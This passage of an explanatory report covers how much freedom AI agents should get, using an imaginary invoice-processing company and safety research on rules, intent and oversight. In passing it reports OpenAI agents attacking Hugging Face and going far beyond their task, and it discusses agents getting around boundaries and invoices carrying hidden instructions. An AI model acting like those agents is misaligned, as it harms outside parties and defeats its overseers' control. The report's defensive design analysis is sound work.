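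A central check can therefore prevent some of the harm that comes from dividing work, but centralised teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents for about the same average success. The study's best-supported result is that adding agents helped less as the single agent got better, with a rough turning point at a single-agent score of 45%. The study tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of its benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. If the pattern holds for stronger models, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks.

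Designers also can't assume that agents are independent just because the plan keeps them apart. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face from one another, but their errors and bad ideas could spread through links that weren't in the design.

### Weighing the features of a task

A single task often has some features that favour latitude and others that favour constraint. The flooded supplier's invoice favours latitude because it is too unusual for a complete procedure. But it also favours constraint, because nobody can be sure of undoing the payment and the sender may be a thief. The designer can often meet both needs by deciding how much freedom to allow for each output instead of for a whole step. The agent needs latitude in its enquiries, because the useful ones are hard to foresee and the fruitless ones do little harm, but the bank account it obtains from them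 needs a firm check.

Slack is harder to classify because it makes both latitude and constraint safer. When there is plenty of time, an agent can try something and correct it, but it can also wait for a person without much harm. When there is no time to spare, a rehearsed response is best if the emergency is familiar, but somebody on the spot may have to improvise if it isn't, as Perrow's dilemma implies.

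Tasks that an adversary might exploit favour constraint, because an agent free to judge each email on its merits gives a thief a chance to persuade it. But a predictable rule can also help the thief. A thief who knows about the £5,000 approval limit will ask for £1,520 to stay under it. The company needs rules that still protect it when the thief knows them, such as confirming every new account through an independent contact.

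Researchers have tested directly how well agents notice different kinds of error, but the evidence that coupling matters is weaker because it comes mainly from accident histories. Experts can also study the same aircraft carriers and disagree about whether they are tightly coupled.

| Feature | Favours constraint when | Favours latitude when | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Someone can list the steps and exceptions in advance | New combinations keep turning up | Moderate: fixed workflows did well where experts had coded the rules, but some of the tests favoured them |
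| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a mistake | Mistakes are cheap to correct | Weak for agents: good reasons and company practice, but little experimental evidence |
| Slack | Time is short and the emergency is familiar | There is time to notice and correct mistakes | Weak to moderate: mostly accident studies, and experts dispute how to read them |
| Quality of feedback | A wrong result looks normal | Errors are obvious and arrive quickly | Fairly strong: in Kraishan's tests, agents noticed error messages far more often than plausible wrong values |
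| Frequency | The same case recurs often enough to repay the cost of a rule | The case is rare or soon changes | Strong on cost, weak on safety |
| Presence of adversaries | Someone gains by deceiving the agent | Nobody has a reason to deceive it | Moderate: agents often miss plausible false information, but few tests compare designs under attack |

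## How can a constraint be written so that it leaves room to adapt?

Before paying into a new bank account, the imaginary company's agent has to phone the supplier's registered contact. The rule is meant to prevent theft, but after the flood it also blocks payments to honest suppliers because the phone is dead. A better rule would still prevent theft but let the agent confirm the account another way.

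### Goals, processes and actions

In 1998, the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted rules into three levels by how much freedom they leave the person following them. Hale, Borys and Adams give industrial examples of each in *Safety regulation*. A goal rule sets an outcome and leaves the method open, such as a yearly limit on the mercury a factory may release. A process rule specifies how people must reach a decision but not what they must decide, such as a requirement that a company assess the risks before starting any new kind of task. An action rule specifies the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a construction site.

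The company could write its rule about new bank accounts at any of these levels:

| Level | Rule for the invoice agent | What the agent may do after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay suppliers what the company owes them, and nobody else | Confirm the account in any way it likes, or simply trust the email |
| Process | Before paying into a new account, get evidence that a thief could not have supplied, and show it to a clerk | Phone a sales representative whom the warehouse already knows, but not rely on a number in the email |
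| Action | Phone the registered contact and read back the account number | Nothing, until the phone works again |

The process rule works best in the flood, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The action rule is much easier to check. As Hale and colleagues point out, an inspector can see that a machine has its guard without waiting for an accident. Likewise, the company can see immediately whether the agent made the phone call. If the company sets only a goal, it may not learn that it has paid a thief until the real supplier complains.

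It takes more action rules than goals to cover the same work, and each rule has more exceptions, so following one may occasionally be dangerous. Regulators also tend to add a rule after an accident that no existing rule covered. Goals have fewer exceptions but leave people less sure what to do, especially when the goal is as vague as "drive safely".

Hale and colleagues argue that somebody always has to turn a goal into a specific action, so the choice is who does it and when. If the company gives the agent only a goal, the agent in effect writes its own action rule for each invoice, and the result is only as good as its judgement. Large firms with complex technology can usually turn goals into actions themselves. Small firms often ignore process rules, or apply only the parts that look like common sense, and ask for simple instructions instead. A designer might similarly give action rules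 to a weak model and process rules to a strong one, though this is only an analogy.

The evidence that looser rules work better is limited. Hale and colleagues found few studies that compared kinds of regulation. One, on electricity companies, found that flexible environmental rules based on outcomes helped productivity and inflexible ones harmed it, but that isn't evidence about safety. Hale and colleagues' paper grew out of work for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that generally favours lighter regulation.

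### Revising rules with the people who use them

A rule at any level can go out of date. When one does, a manager who sees rules as limits on behaviour will look for violations, while one who sees them as something experts adapt will look for bad rules. Hale and Borys try to combine these views in a nine-step cycle, which Hale and colleagues describe in more detail.

In the cycle Hale and Borys propose, supervisors first monitor how people use a rule, then evaluate whether it works and why people depart from it. They enforce the good rules, and staff carry them out and deal with exceptions. The company redesigns or scraps bad or unnecessary rules. Before writing a replacement, it analyses how people actually do the work and decides whether the hazard needs a rule, since better equipment might control it. It then writes, tests and approves the rule, and trains people to use and adapt it. The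 people who follow the rule should take part throughout, particularly in evaluating and redesigning it. Hale and Borys offered the cycle as a benchmark for others to test in the field, so their papers don't show that it reduces accidents.

When an outside authority imposes detailed rules, a company can't redesign or scrap the ones that don't fit. Hale and colleagues think the company then loses its sense of responsibility for the risk and complies only with the letter of the rule. An agent is usually in a similar position, since its designer sets its rules and it may not remember last month's invoices. But the records of its runs can show where a rule keeps failing, and so can the clerk who handles the invoices the agent rejects. The agent could also suggest a new wording, but somebody else should approve it, because rules don't constrain an agent that can rewrite them.

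### Rules for when to use the rules

*Coordination in high-risk organizations* (Grote, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two ways of handling uncertainty. An organisation can minimise it through central plans, detailed procedures and automation, or it can prepare its staff to cope with it on the spot. High-risk organisations often need both, so Grote and colleagues propose flexible rules that deliberately leave people some room in how they apply them.

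They think process rules are especially promising and suggest adding "meta-rules" about when to follow the standard procedure and when to coordinate another way, such as through a leader or team discussion. The invoice agent could have a rule like this: "Phone the registered contact. If two calls fail to connect, look for other evidence that a thief could not have supplied." Most invoices would then get the quick, easily checked phone call, and the agent would gain more freedom only if both calls failed, which software could check. But a thief may know that the phone is dead or may have caused the calls to fail, so the alternative check has to be at least as hard to fool as the call.

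The right amount of standardisation may also depend on the result a company wants. Grote and colleagues cite a 2005 study of technical service teams in which standard procedures were associated with greater customer satisfaction, and creativity with better technical performance. A company could therefore standardise how the agent writes to suppliers but let it decide how to investigate a discrepancy.

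Grote (2011), in *Risk management from an organizational psychology perspective*, treats uncertainty as a neutral source of risk, which an organisation has to manage but needn't always reduce. In later work she argues that organisations should sometimes increase uncertainty on purpose, because people who do highly standardised, repetitive work may stop paying attention. This could easily happen to the clerk who approves payments. If the company occasionally put a simulated fraudulent invoice in her queue, she could no longer assume that every request was harmless. But the company would want less uncertainty about suppliers' bank details, and could ask suppliers to register a second contact before anything goes wrong.

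### Telling the agent the purpose

In the military, a statement of commander's intent explains the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer applies. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this worked in four US Army battalions.

Each battalion commander wrote orders, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders, who then wrote their own orders and briefed him on them. The researchers then presented each company commander with two surprises. In one, something blocked his company's mission, although the battalion could still achieve its larger aim. In the other, his company succeeded more easily than expected and he had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander had separately explained what he would expect in each case, and later watched videos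 of his subordinates' responses. The researchers judged that his statement of intent contained enough information to guide the company commanders.

This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53%, matched their intent, but the researchers rejected six of these. In three, the company commander had made the expected choice only because he misread the situation. In the other three, his response differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of the decisions.

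The lower figure may be too strict. A statement of intent is supposed to allow different solutions, so a different response that the commander accepts isn't clearly a failure. Excluding only the three lucky matches gives 14 out of 32, or 44%. This is still a poor result for an organisation that works hard at communicating intent, though 16 officers are a small sample. The study also had no comparison group without a statement of intent, so we can't tell how much the statements helped.

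The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to both the procedures and the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent. Some planned manoeuvres they had no time to complete, some would not act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission while events nearby endangered the larger plan.

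Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* found no sign that company commanders did better if they had served longer under the same superior, although their time served ranged from one week to 21 months. It also reports that officers sometimes disagreed about the meaning of basic terms, such as "delay".

Shattuck and Woods partly blame how commanders wrote their statements. The army taught commanders to include a purpose, a method and a desired end state, but the method was often so specific that it became a path constraint. When something unexpected blocked the path, the statement was little help. Shattuck and Woods recommend describing a range of acceptable solutions and letting subordinates move freely within it.

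A statement of purpose would tell the invoice agent that the phone call is meant to confirm who owns the account. The agent would then have reason to look for other evidence if the phone is dead, and to reject a call to the number in the email as confirmation. But a purpose can encourage an agent to press on when it should stop. The OpenAI model that posted its result publicly went too far in pursuing its task. Shattuck and Woods think supervisors should pass on constraints and trade-offs as well as goals, so the company might add: "We would rather stop the packing line for a day than pay a stranger."

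The company should also keep the steps. The successful officers used the procedures and the intent together, and an agent given only the purpose would have to work out how to handle every ordinary invoice.

Shattuck and Woods suggest discussing hypothetical situations with subordinates to check that they have understood. This would be easy to do with an agent. The accounts manager could write down what she would do with 50 awkward invoices, then compare her answers with the agent's actions in a test system. Asking the agent to explain the purpose would be a much weaker test, because a model can write a good summary of a policy and still act against it. Where the agent's choices differ from hers, she should also mark which ones she would accept, so that she doesn't penalise it for the flexibility she wanted.

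### Boundaries, undo and a way to stop

Grote and colleagues quote Jens Rasmussen's advice to make the boundaries of safe work explicit and help people learn to cope near them, instead of fighting every departure from a planned path. The company could set boundaries like these for its agent:

- **Access:** The agent may read purchase orders, delivery records and public registers, but it can only propose a change to a supplier's bank details.
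- **Spending:** Payments to accounts added in the past 30 days may not exceed £3,000 a day in total.
- **Irreversible acts:** No money goes to a new account until a clerk has recorded an independent confirmation.

The agent can still choose how to investigate the flooded supplier. The spending limit would allow the £1,520 payment, and it would still apply if a thief got past every other safeguard. If the company reviewed new accounts every five working days, it could lose at most £15,000 to them between reviews, however many invoices the thief sent.

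Provan and Rae (2019), writing for workplace safety professionals, say that the purposes of rules include setting hard boundaries and, separately, providing resources for action. An agent's instructions should make the same distinction. Otherwise, an agent that reads "Phone the registered contact" can't tell whether the call is compulsory or just the usual way to confirm an account.

A boundary can prevent some harm, but it doesn't help the agent deal with trouble. Leveson's three conditions for effective adaptation (noticing trouble, having accurate information in time and being able to intervene) apply to software too. The invoice agent should therefore see failed calls and recent changes to supplier records before the payment goes out. It also needs a safe action, such as putting the payment on hold, which a designer may accidentally remove along with the risky tools.

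Leveson's simplest example of a way to intervene is the "undo" button. For the company, undo might mean keeping the supplier's old bank details and holding new payments for a day. But undo works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the real supplier usually complains about a missing payment after a month, a one-day hold will catch very few frauds unless the company uses the day to check.

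When the agent can't find a safe way forward, it should have a duty to stop and report. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) suggests what makes people willing to stop. During a three-month study of an Australian water company, a researcher went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They found the decision easy when they could see it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

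Procedures sometimes made the crews consider stopping, but rarely made them stop. If a crew couldn't comply with a procedure, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing over the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should give workers other ways to complete a job that they can arrange themselves. The study covered one department in one company, and agents may not stop for the same reasons as plumbers. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly concluded that its agents had lacked a safe exit from impossible tasks.

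The invoice agent should therefore report the flooded supplier's invoice to someone with the authority to approve another form of evidence. Returning it to a clerk who also has only the dead phone number would gain the company nothing. The report should list what the agent has tried, what is missing and when the boxes will run out. The agent can keep making enquiries after it stops the payment.

The company also has to be careful about how it measures success. Leveson describes industries that rewarded groups for the fewest accidents and incidents. Reports fell, but serious accidents increased, because people hid minor incidents that could have revealed a problem. A company that trains or selects agents to return as few invoices as possible could get a similar result.

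### What two developers tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it includes. It thinks firm rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. A short list of absolute prohibitions covers extreme cases, such as helping to create biological weapons. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by making choices that people can reverse, but to take special care before destructive actions. Claude may also report that it can't do a task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting round a safeguard.

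In 2025, OpenAI added a section on the "scope of autonomy" to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It calls for the user and the model to share an understanding of which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including costs and the use of data, and when the model must pause for approval. The scope must also have a time limit, after which the work stops unless the user renews it.

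Both companies let the model choose much of the route. Anthropic relies more on the model understanding the reasons for a limit, which should help in situations nobody discussed. OpenAI's scope is more like a contract for a particular job, so a user can more easily tell whether the model has broken it, but the user may not have thought of floods when agreeing to it. These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went far outside their assigned task.

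### Who enforces the boundary?

That attack suggests the main objection to boundary constraints. A fixed workflow never lets the model choose a forbidden step, but an agent that chooses its own route can try many steps, and some of them may get around the boundary. The boundary therefore protects the company only if software outside the model enforces it or the model reliably respects it.

An agent that respects a written limit 99.9% of the time may still be more likely to break it when it can't finish its task any other way. Its violations would then cluster in the cases the limit was written for.

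It is best to enforce as many limits as possible in software, and to write them so that software can check them. Payment software can apply a £3,000 limit without understanding the invoice. "Never pay an unconfirmed account" is harder to enforce because it depends on who records the confirmation. If the agent can record it, the company is still relying on the agent, but if only a clerk can, the software can block the payment until she does. She may still make a mistake, especially if she sees only the agent's summary of the evidence, so she should make the confirmation call herself.

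This reply doesn't work for every limit. No simple check can show whether the agent has misled or unfairly pressured a supplier. The company can monitor the agent's messages, have a person approve them, or stop it from writing to suppliers at all, but the last two reduce the freedom that the boundary was meant to leave. For limits like these, the company has to decide how far it trusts the model, and that decision may change with each new version.

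Strict enforcement also brings back the dead phone problem, since software will block a legitimate payment just as it would a fraudulent one. Leveson notes that engineers often allow departures from a safety standard but control when people may make them. The company could let two managers jointly release a payment without the usual confirmation. The agent could collect the evidence and ask for the exception, but only the managers could grant it. After the flood, they might look at the 700 boxes in the warehouse and decide that keeping the packing line running was worth risking £1,520.

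## How do designers decide, and when do they change their minds?

Designers can find plenty of published advice on how much freedom to give an agent at the start. Most of it is based on experience rather than experiments, so designers also need a way to revise their first settings.

### What the guidance recommends

In a 2024 guide, Anthropic advises developers to look for the simplest solution possible and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. For many applications, one well-prepared call to a model is enough. If the job needs more, the guide recommends a fixed workflow for well-defined tasks and a self-directing agent for open-ended tasks whose number of steps can't be predicted. Anthropic bases this advice on its work with dozens of teams, the most successful of which used simple designs. But it gives no figures for the other teams, and the successful teams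 may have used simple designs because their problems were easier.

The guide's most specific evidence is about a tool used by Anthropic's coding agent. The agent made mistakes with file locations after moving to another folder. Engineers changed the tool to accept only complete file paths, and the agent then used it flawlessly. The change worked much like the special tube connectors that prevent wrong connections in hospitals.

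A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, still distinguishes workflows from agents, and lists persistence towards a goal as one of agents' strengths. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also persistent, so persistence is a strength only when the agent can reach the goal by acceptable means.

Singapore's framework covers the whole organisation around the agent. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA asks organisations to judge how severe and how likely an error would be. Severity depends on factors such as whether the action is reversible, and likelihood depends on the complexity of the task, the agent's autonomy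 and its exposure to outside content. For process-driven tasks, IMDA recommends having the agent follow a set procedure.

Some of this advice hardly needs an experiment, since an agent can't misuse a tool without access to it. Other parts do, such as IMDA's statement that more autonomy makes errors more likely, for which it offers no measurements. In the COBOL tests, the self-directing agent produced fully working programs more often than the fixed workflow did. IMDA's case studies also come from the companies they describe, which have little reason to volunteer their failures.

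In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that an agent's freedom should change while the work is under way. They draw on contingency theory, a view in management research that no one structure suits every organisation. They think rigid checks are fine in a stable environment, but when a lot is uncertain, they would have people step in as problems arise instead of at planned checkpoints. They also list events that should make whoever delegated a task reconsider, such as a failed check, an overspent budget or an agent that stops responding.

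The most practical proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is to delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and otherwise to split it into smaller parts until each one can be checked. "Deal with the flooded supplier's invoice" is hard to verify, but "Did 700 boxes arrive?" and "Is this firm in the public register?" are easy. Somebody would still have to judge whether the answers show that the claim is genuine, because a thief who had copied the real firm's invoice would pass both checks. They also accept that this much checking may not be worthwhile for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

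All three organisations recommend matching an agent's freedom to the task and involving people at selected points. IMDA and Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind also want stricter controls on irreversible actions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IMDA adapted part of its account of agents from Anthropic's guide, and none of the three tested its advice by building the same system in different ways. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic wants developers to start with as little complexity as possible, while Tomašev and colleagues worry more that fixed plans will fail. This is partly because Anthropic was advising developers of single products, while Tomašev and colleagues had in mind large networks of agents that hire one another.

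### How much freedom people give agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used AI agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It covers Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading most of the data.

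At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

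That is plausible, because people who approve every action can reject the ones they object to, so they have less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more correction. And they were unusually heavy users. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People that keen may have trusted the agent more from the start.

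Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking safety. In about a third of interruptions, the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stepping in works better for code, which people can test before release, than for payments, which may be sent before anyone reviews them.

In the wider sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval before acting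 in 11%. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

About 80% of the sampled actions seemed to have at least one safeguard. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about accounts departments.

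Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that agents can do more work alone, but it can't show how often they would cause a rare disaster.

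Its advice to governments is easier to accept. It opposes requiring people to approve every action, which makes sense given that some testers approved clearly dangerous commands. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale, but would still require approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, so approval habits have probably changed again.

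### Turning agent runs into code

A designer who doesn't yet know the right procedure can let an agent look for one. *Progressive Crystallization* describes how Microsoft did this for faults in its cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, and software records every step. If the same approach keeps working, the system turns it into code in two stages.

| Type of run | Who decides the steps | Reproducible | What it takes to get there |
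|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | The agent, within set bounds; a person approves any changes to the network | About 50% | Nothing: every new kind of fault starts here |
| Hybrid | Code; the model only interprets, classifies or summarises | About 90% | 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same actions in at least 90% of runs, no recent human override, and automatic tests passed |
| Fully coded | Code alone | 100% | 50 successful hybrid runs, classifications at least 99% consistent, a rule for every input seen so far, tests passed without the model, and human review |

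Suppose a carrier starts adding a fuel surcharge to the invoices it sends the company. At first the agent looks up the contract, finds the agreed rate and checks the calculation. After ten successful runs, code would fetch the contract and do the calculation, and the model would only identify the surcharge on the invoice. After 50 more, a written rule could identify the surcharge instead.

These thresholds are low. If an approach has worked ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and after 50 successes it could be nearly 6%. An agent can also be consistently wrong. The automatic tests come from the agent's successful runs, so if it always took the rate from an expired contract and nobody noticed, the code would repeat the mistake and pass. Only the human reviewer would be likely to catch it.

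The system also moves work back to the agent when code stops working. In one case, new firmware changed the format of a command's output, and the code could no longer read it. The system returned the job to the hybrid stage, where the model could handle the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs. This failure was easy to notice, but if the update had kept the format and changed the units, the code might have kept running with the wrong numbers.

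After eight months, code alone handled about 45% of runs, hybrids about 30% and agents about 25%. The cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults roughly doubled, so the total cost fell by more than 40%. The change in the mix is enough to explain the drop in cost per fault. A hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one, so average token use per run falls to 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of its original level, a drop of 72%.

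The evidence on quality is thinner. The platform resolved more than 90% of common kinds of fault by itself, and fewer than 5% of its repairs were false positives, with no effect that customers could see. At 10,000 repairs a month, that could still mean nearly 500 unnecessary repairs. The results come from one organisation, where the paper's author works, and there was no comparison group. The benefit would be smaller where most cases are new.

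The paper claims that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because people can inspect code before it runs and reproduce what it did. That holds for the path the workflow takes, but as the model loses freedom, people also become less involved, since checks on the code replace approvals during the run. An agent's errors tend to be scattered, whereas a faulty rule gets every invoice from the same carrier wrong. The rule's error is easier to find and fix, but it can cost more in the meantime.

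### How long a record justifies more freedom?

Designers can also start with tight limits and loosen them. IMDA suggests doing this in stages, beginning with experienced users, secure tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own employees in October 2025. It limited the agents to less critical systems and blocked connections to outside tools. It began to extend access to other agencies only after building central logging and a controlled way to connect outside tools, so it relied on better controls as well as a good record.

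A good record alone is weak evidence about rare harms. If the chance of harm in each case is p, the chance of no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n exceeds about 3/p. To be 95% confident that an agent causes harm in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company therefore needs about 3,000 cases without harm.

Suppose the invoice company wants to know whether it can stop phoning to confirm new bank accounts. Each call costs £5 in staff time, and a payment to a thief loses £5,000, so dropping the calls saves money only if the agent would wrongly accept fewer than one account in 1,000. Showing this would require 3,000 cases without a mistake, which would take 25 years if suppliers change accounts ten times a month. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cases, or nearly 40 years.

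Even that assumes nothing else changes. The company will replace the model many times in 25 years, and IMDA lists model updates, new tools and changes in the business among the reasons to review an agent again. Thieves may also try harder once they learn that nobody phones.

The company can gather evidence faster without taking the risk. While the clerk still makes the calls, the agent could record what it would have decided, so that its mistakes do no harm. The company could also run thousands of genuine and forged requests through a test system. If the agent accepts forgeries there, the company has a good reason to keep the calls. Rejecting every forgery would be weaker evidence for dropping the calls, because real thieves may be more inventive than the people who wrote the test.

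Reducing the possible loss helps much more. With a £200 cap on the loss, the company could tolerate one wrong account in 40, and about 120 clean cases would be enough, which would take a year instead of 25. Staged loosening therefore suits common, cheap errors, because the company soon learns how often they happen. For rare, expensive errors, the company should keep a firm limit even if the agent's record is perfect.

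### What to monitor

The number of exceptions per hundred cases shows how well the procedure fits the work. If it is normally six and reaches 11 one month, something may have changed, such as a supplier's invoice format. With only 100 invoices, though, that rise could easily be chance, since the count typically varies by two or three either way. With 1,000 invoices, a rise from 60 to 110 would almost certainly be real.

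The reasons for the exceptions matter as much as the number. If the same reason comes up often enough to justify the work, the company can write a rule for it. If the reasons are all different, more rules won't help much, and the cases need a person or an agent with more latitude. Some cases never show up as exceptions because clerks handle them unofficially, so managers also have to ask the clerks what they do outside the procedure.

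IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change the agent's proposals, and how long they take to decide. Few rejections or changes may mean that the agent is good or that the clerk has stopped reading. The company can find out which by planting some wrong proposals among the real ones. If the clerk catches most of them, her approvals are evidence that the agent's proposals are good.

Near misses include a blocked payment to an unconfirmed account and a duplicate invoice that somebody catches before it is paid. They are more common than actual losses, so the company can learn from them sooner. It should compare them with the number of times the error could have happened, since five bad accounts in 60 account changes is a far more worrying rate than five in 6,000 invoices. Near misses could rise because the agent got worse, fraud increased or detection improved, so somebody has to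 read the cases to find out which.

The company also has to check some invoices that went through smoothly, because none of these counts will reveal a wrong result that looks normal. Similarly, Dayos runs biweekly audits of a cross-section of the IT requests its agent handled without an engineer.

### The finished invoice design

The imaginary company can now set limits for each of the six steps.

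| Step | Path | Agent's permissions | Approval | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Code asks the model to fill in set fields | See the invoice, with no tools | None | A clerk types in what the model can't read |
| Match it to an order | The agent may search for the order; code compares the figures | Read orders, deliveries and past payments | None if everything agrees | Treat it as a mismatch |
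| Resolve a mismatch | The agent chooses | Read records and public registers; write to known contacts | A clerk approves any change to the amount owed | Hold the invoice and report to someone who can decide |
| Update supplier details | Set steps, with a choice of evidence | Propose a change | A clerk phones someone the company already trusts | Keep the old details; two managers may allow an exception |
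| Pay | Code only | None | A clerk approves payments above £5,000 | Hold the payment |
| Record the payment | Code only, immediately | None | None, but a clerk checks the bank statement monthly | Hold the supplier's other invoices |

Reading invoices is frequent and easy to specify, so the agent needs no freedom for that step. Outsiders write the invoices, and an invoice might include hidden instructions to change a bank account, but a model without tools can't carry them out.

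When matching an invoice to an order, the agent can search anywhere for the order, but code determines whether the figures agree, because a false match sends the invoice towards payment.

Mismatches are the least predictable part of the work, so the agent chooses what steps to take to resolve them. But it can't commit the company to a new price, because a supplier might hold the company to it.

Supplier details need the strictest check because a wrong account would also affect later payments. The agent collects evidence, and the clerk decides. With this check in place, the company can drop its ten-day wait for unknown suppliers who are owed less than £3,000.

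For payments, the company can follow the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong firm in IMDA's case studies that uses an agent for its payroll. A manager caps the total before each monthly run. The agent works with reference codes instead of employees' bank details, and hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The invoice company's payment software would similarly look up each account itself, so a thief couldn't get their own account number into a payment by sending a persuasive email. The £3,000 daily limit on payments to recently added accounts would still apply.

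Code records each payment immediately so that the company doesn't pay a duplicate invoice the same evening. If the entry fails, the code holds that supplier's other invoices until someone fixes the entry.

When the flooded supplier's invoice arrives, code finds that the firm, the price and the account don't match. The agent learns from the warehouse that 700 boxes came and finds the sister firm in the public register. It checks that 700 boxes at £2.30, less £90, come to £1,520. The registered contact's phone is dead, but the warehouse has long had a mobile number for one of the old supplier's sales representatives. The clerk phones him, confirms the account and approves the higher price, and the payment goes out before Friday. If he hadn't answered, the agent would have sent the two managers its evidence and the date the boxes would run out.

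Six months later, the company reviews the rule that a clerk must approve any change to the amount owed. It has processed 6,000 invoices, 600 of them with a mismatch. The difference was £20 or less in 410 of those, and the clerk changed the agent's proposal in only three of the 410. She caught 17 of 20 planted errors, so she probably missed few real ones.

With three errors in 410 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 1.9% (at 95% confidence), or 2.2% after allowing for errors the clerk missed. At £20 per error, the average loss would be at most 44p per case, while the clerk's three-minute review costs about £1. The company therefore lets the agent settle differences of up to £20, with a limit of £50 per supplier per month, and the clerk audits one in 20. If differences of £18 or £19 become more common, suppliers may have discovered the limit, and the company will restore full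 approval while it investigates.

Of the 410 cases, 150, or 25 a month, involved the same carrier's fuel surcharge. Based on the earlier figures, code written by hand would have to handle 800 cases, nearly three years' worth, to make up for the effort of writing it. Code that a model drafted and a person checked would need only 80, so the company tries that first.

In the same six months, suppliers changed their bank accounts 60 times, and the clerk agreed with the agent every time. But 60 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 5%, and each error could cost thousands of pounds, so she keeps making the calls.
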